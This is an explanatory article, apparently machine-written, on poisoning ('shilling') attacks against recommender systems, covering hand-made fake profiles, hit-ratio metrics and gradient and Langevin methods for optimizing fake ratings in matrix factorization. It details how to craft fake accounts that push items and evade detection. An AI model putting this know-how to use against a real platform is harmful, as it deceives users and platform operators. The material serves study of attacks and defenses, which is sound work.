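# Poisoning attacks on recommender systems by gradients, generative adversarial networks and reinforcement learning

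## How recommenders learn from ratings and how fake accounts mislead them

A recommender system is software that picks which items from a large catalogue to show each user, such as films on a streaming service, products in a shop or posts in a feed. Most recommenders estimate what each user will like next by learning from what people have rated, clicked and bought. Almost anyone can open an account on a public platform and add to this data, and some people have reason to add false data. A poisoning attack corrupts a recommender's training data, usually through a batch of accounts that one attacker controls. Older papers call this a shilling attack, after the shill who poses as a happy customer.

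The motive is mostly commercial. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) mentions that Sony Pictures admitted in 2001 to promoting its films with quotes from invented critics. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Tang, Wen and Wang, 2020) cites a report that one extra star on a product raises the seller's revenue by 5 to 9%. It is less clear how often anyone acts on this motive. Lam and Riedl's research group ran a live film recommender, MovieLens, and one long-standing user was convinced that people were shilling its new releases. Lam and Riedl looked hard for signs of this and found none.

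### From ratings to a ranked list

A recommender learns from a matrix with one row for each user and one column for each item. An entry can hold explicit feedback, such as a rating of four stars out of five, or implicit feedback, which the platform infers from purchases, viewing history or searches. A matrix of explicit ratings is almost empty because users rate only a small fraction of the items. Implicit feedback is usually recorded as 1 where the platform observed an interaction and 0 everywhere else, so a 0 may mean that the user dislikes the item or has never come across it.

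The recommender has to fill in what is missing. Much of the literature on poisoning takes matrix factorization as its victim, a method that Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, explained after their success in the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings. The method gives every user $u$ a short list of numbers, the vector $p_u$, and every item $i$ a vector $q_i$ of the same length, say 20 to 100 numbers. The predicted rating is the product of the two:

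$$\hat r_{ui} = q_i^\top p_u$$

In words: multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up. One entry of a film's vector might come to measure how serious the film is, and the matching entry of a user's vector how much that user cares for serious films. Nobody assigns these meanings. They fall out of the fitting, which looks for the vectors that minimize

$$\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{known}} \left(r_{ui}-q_i^\top p_u\right)^2+\lambda\left(\|q_i\|^2+\|p_u\|^2\right)$$

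The first term is the squared error on the known ratings. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the vectors' entries small so that the model does not simply memorize those ratings. There are two common ways to fit the model. Stochastic gradient descent goes through the ratings one at a time and adjusts the corresponding user and item vectors to reduce the error. Alternating least squares fixes all the user vectors and solves exactly for the item vectors, then fixes the item vectors and solves for the user vectors, and repeats.

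Working versions also include a bias for each user and item. In Koren and colleagues' example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get half a star more than that, and Joe rates films 0.3 stars below average. The model therefore starts from 3.9 stars for Joe and *Titanic* before adjusting for Joe's tastes.

In online shops and feeds, people usually look at a top-K list, the K items with the highest predicted scores for them, and seldom at the predicted ratings themselves. Lam and Riedl found in the MovieLens logs that the median browsing session ended within the first 40 films. A film that climbs from rank 3,000 to rank 500 therefore gains no noticeable exposure, so the attacker is competing for a few dozen slots at the top of the list.

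### How a stranger's ratings reach Alice

An older type of recommender shows the mechanism most plainly. A user-based neighbourhood method finds the people whose past ratings correlate best with Alice's and borrows their opinion of items she has not seen. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, built a small example around this method, in which readers score books from 0 to 1 and an author called Eve wants to sell Item 6. These are some of its rows:

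| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Correlation with Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | | ? | |
| User 2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| User 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | | 0.0 | 0.97 |
| User 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.87 |
| Eve's account A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Eve's account B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | | 1.0 | 0.97 |

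Without Eve's accounts, the reader closest to Alice is User 3, who gave Item 6 a zero, so the system predicts a zero for Alice. Eve's account A copies Alice's ratings and adds a top score for Item 6. It correlates perfectly with Alice, so the prediction rises from 0 to 1 without any change to Alice's account. Using the three nearest readers instead of one doesn't prevent this, because two of them are Eve's accounts.

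Matrix factorization consults no neighbours, but all users share the item vectors, and fake ratings travel through those. Take the simplest possible case, with one number per user and one per item, no penalty term, and ratings counted as stars above or below average. If the user numbers stay fixed, the least-squares value for an item is

$$q=\frac{\sum_u p_u r_u}{\sum_u p_u^2}$$

where the sums run over everyone who rated it. Suppose two real users, both with $p=1$, rated an obscure film one star below average. Then $q=-1$, and the model predicts one star below average for every other user with $p=1$. Now three fake accounts, also at $p=1$, rate it two stars above average. The sum becomes $(-1-1+2+2+2)/5=0.8$, and everyone with that taste sees a film that looks better than most. If 200 real users had rated the film instead of two, the same three accounts would have moved $q$ only from $-1$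 to about $-0.96$.

A fake account has to rate more than its target item, because its other ratings determine its own number $p$, and therefore which users it affects and in which direction. If those ratings had put the three accounts at $p=-1$, the taste opposite to that of the real users, their high ratings of the target item would have lowered $q$ to $-1.6$.

### What the attacker wants, can afford and knows

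A push attack raises a target item in other people's recommendations, and a nuke attack lowers it. Lam and Riedl list another aim, general degradation, where the attacker worsens recommendations throughout the service until users stop trusting it. A competing platform might want this. Most of the research is about push attacks, which are what a seller wants.

Attackers pursue all of these aims by changing the training data. In an evasion attack, the attacker instead alters the input to a model that has already been trained. Against a recommender, that would mean breaking into other people's accounts to rewrite their histories, which is much harder than opening new accounts. Tang and colleagues set such break-ins aside as ordinary hacking.

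A poisoning attack takes effort, which *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, by Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, divides into learning about the system and entering the ratings. The paper notes that a site can make entering ratings harder by limiting how fast a profile may grow. Tests that screen out bots also make it harder. Researchers represent the attacker's effort with an attack budget. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) uses two numbers, the count of fake profiles and the count of items in each. Other papers set the number of fake profiles as a percentage of real users. MovieLens 100K, a widely used data set, has 943 users, 1,682 films and 100,000 ratings, so a "1% attack" on it means about ten accounts, as *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*, by Williams,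 Bhaumik and colleagues, notes. On a service with a hundred million users, 1% would mean a million accounts, so percentage budgets are not comparable across systems of different sizes.

The attacker's knowledge matters at least as much. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems*, classify attackers using labels common in computer security. A white-box attacker has the training data, the model's design and its fitted parameters. A grey-box attacker has part of this, typically the data without the model. A black-box attacker has neither and can only query the system and observe its output. A grey-box attacker who has the data can train a surrogate model, compute fake profiles that work against it, and inject them into the real platform, hoping they work there too. Transferability is the degree to which profiles that work against the surrogate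 also work against the real system.

Researchers disagree about whether attackers can get the interaction data they need. Tang and colleagues thought in 2020 that they could, because Amazon's ratings and reviews, Twitter's follower lists and Quora's upvotes were all public. *Spattack* (2025), a study of recommenders that train across users' own devices, criticizes earlier attacks for assuming access to all or a large part of the interaction histories, when real histories are sparse, scattered or private. These views can both be right because they concern different platforms.

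Papers can use the label "black-box" for attackers of very different strength. The "black-box" attacker in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* does not have the model but has some of the training data, which makes it grey-box in Zhao and colleagues' terms. *AlignPoison* (2026) uses the term more strictly. It targets generative recommenders, which produce the next item much as a language model produces the next word. Its attacker can see the catalogue, send the system invented histories and read the top-K list it returns, but has no real users' histories and no figures for each item's overall popularity.

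### Profiles made by hand

A fake profile gives the target item the highest possible rating in a push attack and the lowest in a nuke attack. It also includes ratings for a number of filler items, which influence the model or make the account look ordinary, and leaves all other items unrated. The classic hand-designed attacks differ only in which filler items they use and what ratings they give them. Newer methods still have to beat these attacks as baselines.

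In the random attack, each filler rating is drawn at random around the mean of all ratings in the system. For MovieLens, Lam and Riedl used a mean of 3.6 stars and a standard deviation of 1.1, which an outsider could guess fairly well. In the average attack, each filler rating is drawn around the mean for that item. This requires more knowledge, though many sites display these means. The bandwagon attack gives the highest rating to the target and a few bestsellers, and fills in the rest at random. Because nearly everyone has rated the bestsellers, the fake profile overlaps with nearly everyone's, and the attacker only needs to know which items are popular. Mobasher and colleagues found the bandwagon attack about as strong as the average attack against user-based recommenders.

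Lam and Riedl tested the random and average attacks on MovieLens data from 7,463 users and 3,404 films, with 22 films as targets and between 25 and 100 fake accounts. Against the user-based method, the average attack raised the targets' predicted ratings by 1.03 stars with 25 accounts and 1.30 with 100. The random attack raised them by 0.50 and 0.83 stars, respectively. Item-based methods, which compare the rating patterns of items instead of people, were much less affected. With 100 accounts, the average attack raised predicted ratings by 0.47 stars and the random attack by 0.07.

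That sturdiness depended on the attack. Mobasher and colleagues designed a segmented attack for item-based systems, in which fake accounts give top ratings to the target and a handful of well-known horror films, and one star to everything else they rate. The system then treats the target as similar to those horror films. In Williams and colleagues' tests, about ten such accounts raised the item-based system's predicted rating for the target by about 0.6 stars among horror fans, the customers a seller of a horror film would want to reach.

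### Counting hits

Stars gained, or prediction shift, is a poor measure of success for the reason already given: an item can gain a star and still sit far below the visible list. Most recent work reports the hit ratio, the share of users whose top K recommendations contain the target item $t$:

$$\text{HR@}K=\frac{\text{number of users with } t \text{ in their top } K}{\text{number of users}}$$

The two measures can rank attacks in opposite orders. In Lam and Riedl's item-based tests, 100 average-attack accounts produced nearly seven times the prediction shift of 100 random-attack accounts, but the random attack put more target films into users' recommendation lists.

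Even the hit ratio can mislead when a paper reports only its percentage increase. Lam and Riedl counted how many of their 22 target films appeared in an average user's top 40. Under the item-based method, the strongest push attack raised this count by 229%, but only from 0.24 to 0.79 films, so the average user still saw fewer than one of the 22. Dividing the counts by 22 gives the average HR@40, which rose from about 1.1% to 3.6%. Under the user-based method, the count rose by 1,918%, from 0.57 to about 11.5 films, and the average HR@40 rose from 2.6% to 52%. The target films then filled more than a quarter of the average user's top 40.

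The problem gets worse as the starting value approaches zero. If a service has 100,000 users and two of them see the target item in their top ten, an attack that raises this to twenty increases the audience tenfold, but HR@10 rises only from 0.002% to 0.02%, and the item reaches just 18 more people. Another attack that takes an item from 5,000 people to 10,000 only doubles the audience, yet it reaches 5,000 more people. A multiple therefore means little without the hit ratios before and after the attack. Starting values are usually near zero because attackers tend to push obscure items.

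### Why hand-made profiles fall short

Lam and Riedl's fake accounts rated all 3,404 films in the system, and the two researchers conceded that an operator could catch them just by looking for users with absurd numbers of ratings. Rating fewer films avoids this problem. The average attack remains effective with fewer ratings, but the random attack, according to Williams and colleagues, usually needs a rating for every item to have much effect.

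A more serious weakness of these fake accounts is that they all come from one template. They give the same target the same extreme rating, often give the same bestsellers five stars, and scatter their filler ratings around the same averages. Real people's ratings are linked by taste. Someone who loves *Alien* probably has views on *The Shining*, and independent random draws contain no such links. Tang and colleagues note that hand-designed profiles correlate strongly with one another and sometimes form clusters of their own. Detectors were already exploiting this by 2009. *Effective diverse and obfuscated attacks on model-based recommender systems* (2009) describes a highly accurate one that groups the fakes together using principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the main directions of variation in data. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Poisoning Attacks and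 Defenses in Recommender Systems* that once defenders have worked out a fixed pattern, they can recognize it every time.

Recipes are also not optimized for the attacker's goal. They rely on the designer's hunch about what will influence the model, which can be wrong. When Lam and Riedl used 100 random-attack accounts to try to demote their target films under the item-based method, the films' presence in top-40 lists rose by 333%, and the researchers were unsure why.

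### The attack as an optimization problem

The alternative is to write down what the attacker wants and compute the ratings that bring it about. Let $X$ be the real data, $X'$ the fake data and $\theta$ the parameters of the recommender, which in matrix factorization are the vectors of the real users, the fake users and the items. The attacker's task is then

$$\min_{X'}\ L_{\text{attack}}(\theta^*)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \big[L_{\text{train}}(X,\theta)+L_{\text{train}}(X',\theta)\big]$$

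This is a bi-level problem, one optimization inside another. The inner one is ordinary training: the recommender fits its parameters to real and fake data together, with no idea which is which. The outer one belongs to the attacker, who picks $X'$ so that the parameters which come out of training, $\theta^*$, serve the attack. For a push attack on item $t$, Tang and colleagues use

$$L_{\text{attack}}=-\sum_{u\ \text{real}}\log\frac{e^{\hat r_{ut}}}{\sum_i e^{\hat r_{ui}}}$$

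The fraction converts a user's predicted scores into shares that add up to one and gives the target's share. The loss counts only real users and is small when the target outscores everything else for them. It is used in place of the hit ratio, which is hard to optimize directly because it stays the same until the target enters a user's list, and then jumps.

With a different loss, the same formulation describes attacks that demote an item (nuke attacks) or degrade the whole system. The constraint on the trained parameters $\theta^*$ makes the problem hard because, strictly, measuring the effect of changing one fake click requires retraining the recommender.

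An attacker cannot feasibly try every possible set of fake data. With implicit feedback, each fake account either clicks an item or does not, so $m$ accounts and $n$ items allow $2^{m\times n}$ different fake data sets. With ten items, one account allows 1,024 data sets, two accounts about a million, and ten accounts about $10^{30}$. For a 1% attack on MovieLens 100K, which uses ten accounts, the exponent is 16,820 and the number of data sets has more than 5,000 digits. Limiting the number of clicks barely helps. One account that may click just 30 films besides the target still has around $10^{64}$ possible profiles, and testing each one takes a separate training run.

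Researchers have got around this in three ways. The first is to differentiate through training, which means computing how the attack loss would change if each fake entry changed slightly, then adjusting the entries along that gradient. The attacker needs access to a model for this, either the victim's or a surrogate. The second is to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network produces fake profiles while another learns to tell them from real ones. This keeps the search to profiles that a real person might plausibly have, but it requires a good sample of real profiles to learn from. The third is to treat the recommender as a black box and use reinforcement learning. A program enters ratings, measures how often the target is recommended, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that frequency. This method works without a model of the recommender but needs many rounds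 of feedback. The gradient approach came first. In Awesome RecSys Poisoning, the paper list for *A Survey of Poisoning Attacks and Countermeasures in Recommender Systems*, the earliest data-poisoning attack on matrix factorization dates from 2016, and PoisonRec, a reinforcement-learning attack, from 2020.

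## Following the gradient through matrix factorization

To improve a fake profile step by step, an attacker has to know how the trained recommender would change if one fake rating went up a little. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, approximated this change for matrix factorization. They adapted a method that Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, had developed for simpler models. The method differentiates the equations that hold once training has finished, rather than the training run itself. In one of Mei and Zhu's examples, an attacker alters a century of ice records from a Wisconsin lake until linear regression no longer shows a warming trend.

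Li and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who knows the algorithm, its settings and every rating. They justify this with Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule from cryptography that a system's security should be judged as if the opponent knew how it works. For $m$ real users, the attack budget allows $\alpha m$ fake accounts, each rating up to $B$ items with values between $-\Lambda$ and $\Lambda$. In the experiments, ratings run from $-2$ to $2$.

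### What the attacker maximizes

Let $\bar r_{ui}$ be the rating that the clean model predicts for user $u$ and item $i$, and $\hat r_{ui}$ the prediction after poisoning. An availability attack, Lam and Riedl's "general degradation", moves the predictions as far as possible from where they were:

$$R_{\text{av}}=\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{unrated}}\left(\hat r_{ui}-\bar r_{ui}\right)^2$$

The sum covers only real users. Its derivative with respect to any one prediction is $2(\hat r_{ui}-\bar r_{ui})$, so the attack keeps pushing each prediction further in the direction it has already moved. The sum measures distance from the clean model's predictions without using the true ratings, so the attack could even improve a prediction that the clean model got wrong.

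An integrity attack raises or lowers particular items. The attacker picks a set $J$ of them, gives each a weight $w_i$ (negative for items to demote), and adds up the weighted predictions over all real users:

$$R_{\text{in}}=\sum_{u}\sum_{i\in J}w_i\,\hat r_{ui}$$

This is the push or nuke attack of the previous section, measured by average predicted rating instead of hit ratio. The hybrid objective is $\mu_1R_{\text{av}}+\mu_2R_{\text{in}}$. Its most interesting setting has a negative $\mu_1$, which penalizes the attacker for every prediction that changes. The attacker then tries to raise the target while keeping the rest of the service looking the same, which Li and colleagues call leaving a "light trace".

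### The derivative of an item vector

Write $x_{fi}$ for the rating that fake account $f$ gives to item $i$, and $\theta$ for all the vectors in the trained model. The chain rule splits the slope of the attacker's objective into two factors:

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial x_{fi}}=\frac{\partial R}{\partial\theta}\cdot\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial x_{fi}}$$

The first factor is easy to compute. If the attacker is promoting a single target $t$ with weight $w$, for instance, the gradient of $R_{\text{in}}$ with respect to the item vector $q_t$ is $w$ times the sum of the real users' vectors. The second factor is hard to compute because there is no explicit formula for $\theta$.

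There is a formula for the state in which training ends, though. When the fit has converged, no small change to any vector can reduce the training loss, and for the vector of item $i$ this means

$$\lambda q_i=\sum_{u\ \text{rated}\ i}\left(r_{ui}-p_u^\top q_i\right)p_u$$

Here $u$ runs over real and fake accounts alike. Collecting the terms in $q_i$ on one side gives

$$q_i=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_{u\ \text{rated}\ i}p_up_u^\top\Big)^{-1}\sum_{u\ \text{rated}\ i}r_{ui}\,p_u$$

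where $I$ is the identity matrix. The fake rating $x_{fi}$ is one of the $r_{ui}$ in the last sum. If all the user vectors stay where they are, the slope follows at once:

$$\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial x_{fi}}\approx\Big(\lambda I+\sum_{u\ \text{rated}\ i}p_up_u^\top\Big)^{-1}p_f$$

How far the item's vector moves depends on the fake account's vector $p_f$ and the matrix that multiplies it. This matrix shrinks as more people rate the item, so items with few ratings are easy to move. With vectors of 20 numbers, the attacker only has to invert one 20-by-20 matrix for each item.

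Li and colleagues set the corresponding slope for real users' vectors to zero, reasoning that real users' ratings do not change. An experiment by Shams and Leith (2023), in *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, gives this some support. When they froze the item vectors, added fake accounts and refitted the user vectors, no real user's vector changed. The attack worked when they instead froze the user vectors and refitted the item vectors. Ordinary training updates both, however, so a fake rating changes an item's vector, which then changes the vectors of everyone who rated that item.

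### One fake rating worked by hand

An example with one factor per user and per item shows what the approximation leaves out. Three honest users, each with factor 1, have given a film ratings that add up to 1.5, and $\lambda=1$. Without an attack, the film's factor is $1.5/(1+3)=0.375$. Now one fake account rates the film $x$.

Suppose first that the fake account's factor is frozen at 1. Then $q=(1.5+x)/5$. As the fake rating goes from 0 to 2, the film's factor goes from 0.30 to 0.70, and the slope is 0.2 all the way. Shams and Leith (2023), in *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, write this kind of update in a form that makes it easier to read. Here it becomes

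$$q_{\text{new}}-q_{\text{old}}=0.2\,(x-0.375)$$

The bracketed term is the difference between the fake rating and the rating the model predicts for such a user. A fake rating of 0.375 would match the prediction and change nothing, while a zero lowers the film's predicted rating.

But the fake account's factor isn't frozen in a real recommender, which fits it like any other. Suppose the account has rated nothing else. Its factor $p$ and the film's factor $q$ then have to satisfy two equations at once:

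$$p=\frac{xq}{1+q^2}\qquad\qquad q=\frac{1.5+px}{4+p^2}$$

Solving them for three ratings, with the honest users still fixed, gives the following.

| Fake rating | Film's factor, fake account frozen at 1 | Fake account's refitted factor | Film's factor after refitting | Slope by Li and colleagues' formula | True slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
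| 2 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

In the top row, an account whose only rating is zero gets a factor of zero, so it has no effect on the film. The slope there is 0, not the 0.2 of the frozen calculation. Li and colleagues' formula gives the correct slope here because their attacker retrains the model before each calculation and uses the refitted factor. The formula is wrong in lower rows. At a rating of 2, it gives 0.19, about a third below the true slope of 0.28. It includes the direct effect of a higher rating on the film but omits an indirect one. A higher rating also raises the fake account's own factor, by 0.60 per point, and a larger factor gives the account more influence on the film.

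Mei and Zhu's general method would catch both, because it differentiates all the equations together. But it assumes a convex learner, whose training loss has a single minimum, and matrix factorization isn't convex. It would also take a lot of computation here. For 138,000 users and 27,000 films with 20 numbers each, the joint system has 3.3 million unknowns, while the shortcut solves for 20 at a time. Tang and colleagues objected in 2020 to gradients that, like the shortcut's, hold the user vectors constant.

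### Projected gradient ascent

With the derivative in hand, the attack is a loop:

1. Pick $B$ items at random for each fake account and give them random ratings.
2. Train the recommender on the real and fake data together.
3. Compute the slope of the objective with respect to every fake rating.
4. Move each fake rating a small step in the direction of its slope.
5. Clip any rating that has left the permitted range back to $-\Lambda$ or $\Lambda$, and return to step 2.

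The "projection" in the method's name refers to clipping. In the example above, suppose the attacker maximizes the sum of the three honest users' predictions, starting with a fake rating of 1 and using a step size of 2. The slope is 3 times 0.09, or 0.27, so the rating moves to 1.54. After retraining, the slope is 0.45, and the next step raises the rating to 2.44, which clipping reduces to the maximum of 2. The film's predicted rating ends at 0.69.

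If the rating starts at $-1$, the same loop lowers it to $-2$ and stops, yet the film still ends at 0.69. The account has rated nothing else, so the model fits it as a user whose tastes are the opposite of everyone else's, and a very low rating from such a user counts in the film's favor. If the rating starts at exactly 0, it stays there.

A real attacker avoids this by having the account rate filler items, which determine its factor. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (2016), Li and colleagues draw the rated items at random, because searching over all possible sets of items is intractable, and optimize only the rating values. In NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper, one reviewer suspected that this might "severely harm" the attack, since an attacker would surely prefer some items to others.

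The formula is even more limited for a pure push attack, because the objective depends only on the target's vector and the real users' vectors. In the approximation, the target's vector changes only with ratings of the target, and the real users' vectors stay fixed. The slope for every filler rating is therefore zero, so the fillers keep their random starting values. Only the target rating changes, rising to the cap, and the result is close to the random attack that Lam and Riedl tested in 2004. The gradient is more useful for an availability attack, where every rated item counts towards the objective and every fake rating has its own slope.

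As written, the procedure doesn't reserve a place for the target among each account's ratings. With 25 ratings per account and a catalogue of 1,700 films, a random draw would include the target in one account out of 68, so a push attacker has to add it by hand. The loop also produces fractional ratings, which an attacker would have to round on a site that accepts only whole stars.

### The nuclear-norm variant

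Li and colleagues worked out a second version for recommenders that fill in the matrix differently. Such a recommender fits the whole table of predictions without fixing the length of the vectors in advance, and adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the table's nuclear norm to the error it minimizes. The nuclear norm is the sum of the table's singular values, which measure how strongly each independent pattern of taste shows up in it. The penalty shrinks the weaker patterns to zero, so a short list of numbers per user and item again describes the result. This problem is convex, unlike ordinary factorization, and training finds the global optimum.

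The drawback is that the nuclear norm has kinks where it has no derivative. Li and colleagues get around them with the weaker optimality condition that still holds at a kink. They write the fitted table as $PSQ^\top$, with the singular values on the diagonal of $S$, and the condition for each known rating becomes

$$r_{ui}=p_u^\top(S+\lambda I)\,q_i+\lambda w_{ui}$$

where $w_{ui}$ is a leftover term that the kinks allow. For each item this gives one linear equation per rater. There may be too few equations to determine $q_i$ or too many to satisfy, so they add a small smoothing constant $\tau$ that forces a unique answer. The slope then has the same shape as before:

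$$\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial x_{fi}}\approx\left(B_i^\top B_i+\tau I\right)^{-1}(S+\lambda I)\,p_f$$

The matrix $B_i$ has one row, $p_u^\top(S+\lambda I)$, for each account that rated the item. The singular values also have a gradient, since fake data can strengthen or weaken a whole pattern of taste. This model is slower to train, and Li and colleagues tested the variant on only 1,000 users and 1,700 films. The results resembled those for ordinary factorization.

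### Sampling profiles instead of optimizing them

Accounts that rate films at random are conspicuous, because real people mostly rate the films that everyone has seen. Li and colleagues' second method therefore gives up some damage in exchange for more ordinary profiles. It treats the fake data as something to sample from a probability distribution that favours two things at once:

$$p(X'\mid X)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(-\sum_{f,i}\frac{(x_{fi}-\xi_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}+\beta R\Big)$$

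The first term is the prior, under which ratings of item $i$ are normally distributed with mean $\xi_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. The attacker computes both from the real data. The second term rewards success in the attack, and $\beta$ sets its weight relative to the prior. At $\beta=0$, the fake ratings are drawn from the prior alone.

Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, since $R$ depends on a training run. Li and colleagues borrow a technique from Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, who developed it to sample the parameters of a model. Each round retrains the recommender, computes the attack slope $g$ for every fake rating as before, and updates the rating by

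$$x\ \leftarrow\ x+\frac{s}{2}\left(\frac{\xi_i-x}{\sigma_i^2}+\beta g\right)+\varepsilon$$

where $s$ is the step size and $\varepsilon$ is fresh random noise with variance $s$. The first term in the bracket pulls the rating back towards the ordinary mean, and the second pulls it towards the attacker's goal. Without noise, every rating would settle at a compromise and stay there. With noise of just this size, the ratings keep wandering, and over many small steps they visit each value as often as the distribution says they should.

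If $g$ stays roughly constant, the fake ratings of an item keep their variance $\sigma_i^2$, and their mean shifts from $\xi_i$ to $\xi_i+\beta\sigma_i^2g$. For a film with mean 0.3, variance 0.5 and attack slope $g=1$, setting $\beta=0.6$ moves the mean to 0.6. The shift is larger for films on which opinions differ widely, where an unusual rating stands out less. Values of $\beta$ are hard to compare across experiments, because $R$ is a sum over all users and the same $\beta$ therefore gives the attack more weight on a larger service.

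The sampler assigns every fake account a number for every film in the catalogue. A last step keeps the $B$ numbers furthest from zero and discards the rest. This step appears to steer the accounts towards popular films. Li and colleagues' formula for $\xi_i$ averages over all users. If blanks count as zeros, a film that 30% of users have rated at exactly 1 has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.46, while one that 0.1% have rated at 1 has a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The popular film's numbers are therefore usually further from zero, so the last step usually keeps them.

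In a pure push attack, the gradient of the attack objective with respect to the filler ratings is zero here too, so the fillers are just draws from the prior. The resulting profile closely resembles Lam and Riedl's average attack, with fillers that lean towards popular films.

### Tests on MovieLens

Li and colleagues tested both methods on a MovieLens data set of 20 million ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 users, and kept only users with at least 20 ratings. For the integrity attacks, they picked one film at random from those with an average predicted rating of about 0.8. They compared the methods with a uniform attack, which picks both the items and the ratings at random.

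Plain gradient ascent changed predictions the most, followed closely by the Langevin method. Both changed predictions more than the uniform attack did, including those for the chosen film. When the aim was to demote the film, its average predicted rating fell from 0.8 to about $-0.3$, equivalent to a drop from 3.8 to 2.7 stars on a one-to-five scale. It fell only to about $-0.1$ when the attacker also wanted to leave the other predictions undisturbed.

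The margins between the attacks are less impressive than their ranking. One of the NeurIPS reviewers pointed out that, for availability attacks, the optimized profiles did hardly better than random ones until fake accounts reached 10 or even 15% of users. Ten per cent of 138,000 users is 13,800 accounts. The same reviewer called the uniform attack a strawman, since nobody who wanted to promote a film would give it a random rating. The complaint is fair, and the zero slopes on filler ratings strengthen it. A push attack may beat uniform ratings only because it gives the target the top rating. The random and average attacks also do this, so they would have been the right comparison.

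Push attacks need far fewer fake accounts than 10% of the user base, at least on obscure items. In *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, Fang, Gong and Liu (2020) tested both of Li and colleagues' methods on 8,844 users of Amazon's digital music store, with full knowledge of the recommender and 20 fillers per account. Before the attack, a randomly chosen target appeared in the top ten of 0.17% of users. With 1% fake accounts, about 88 of them, this share (HR@10) rose to 18.0% for gradient ascent and 19.9% for the Langevin method. On Yelp it rose from 0.15% to 41.6% and 41.0%, respectively. The Langevin method's more ordinary profiles were thus about as effective in these tests, which fits the view that neither method does much with the fillers in a push attack. Fang and colleagues used the same item-vector derivative in their own attack. Factorization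 surrogates are still in use, and *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) computes its profiles against one.

The only evidence for stealth is a paired t-test that Li and colleagues used to compare which items the fake and real users had rated. A t-test checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, and its p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the groups were the same. For plain gradient profiles, p was below 0.05, so the test distinguished them from normal users. For Langevin profiles at $\beta=0.6$, p was about 0.7.

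This result falls well short of showing that the profiles would escape detection. A p-value of 0.7 means only that this test found no difference in this sample, not that a profile has a 70% chance of passing for real. Li and colleagues also chose $\beta=0.6$ by looking at how the p-value changed with $\beta$, so the test wasn't an independent measure of stealth. It also covered only which films an account had rated, not the ratings themselves or how they related to each other. The prior treats every film separately, so the sampled fillers, like those in hand-made profiles, lack the correlations that real users' tastes produce. Li and colleagues suggest that a defender look for unusual correlations between ratings. Of all the attacks that Fang and colleagues tried, their trained classifier caught the plain gradient profiles most often.

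## Gradients through full training runs, graphs and neural recommenders

Li and colleagues' formula describes a model that has finished training, and it holds the real users' vectors still. In 2020, Tang and colleagues set out to compute the slope without that shortcut, by differentiating through the training run itself. They begin by splitting the slope of the attack loss into two parts:

$$\frac{dL_{\text{attack}}}{dX'}=\frac{\partial L_{\text{attack}}}{\partial X'}+\frac{\partial L_{\text{attack}}}{\partial\theta^*}\cdot\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial X'}$$

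The first part, the direct term, matters only if the recommender uses the fake data when making predictions. The second part captures the effect of training on the fake data, where a fake click changes the trained parameters $\theta^*$, and these change what real users see. For matrix factorization trained by gradient descent, the direct term is zero, because ratings affect predictions only through the fitted vectors.

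Tang and colleagues object that earlier attacks ignored the second part completely. This is a little unfair to Li and colleagues, whose gradient includes the effect of a fake rating on an item's vector. Tang and colleagues count this effect as part of the direct term, because alternating least squares gives an explicit formula for the item vectors once the user vectors are fixed.

### Unrolling the training run

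Each step of gradient descent takes the current parameters and the data and returns slightly better parameters:

$$\theta^{(l)}=\theta^{(l-1)}-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big(\theta^{(l-1)},X'\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $L_{\text{train}}$ covers the real data too. Unrolling treats all $L$ steps as one long calculation and applies the chain rule to it from the end backwards:

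1. Train the surrogate model for $L$ steps and store the parameters after each one.
2. Compute $g^{(L)}$, the slope of the attack loss with respect to the final parameters.
3. Go back one step at a time with $g^{(l-1)}=(I-\alpha H)\,g^{(l)}$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at that step.
4. At each step, work out how the fake data altered the update, multiply by $g^{(l)}$, and add the result to the total.

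Software for training neural networks does the last three steps automatically.

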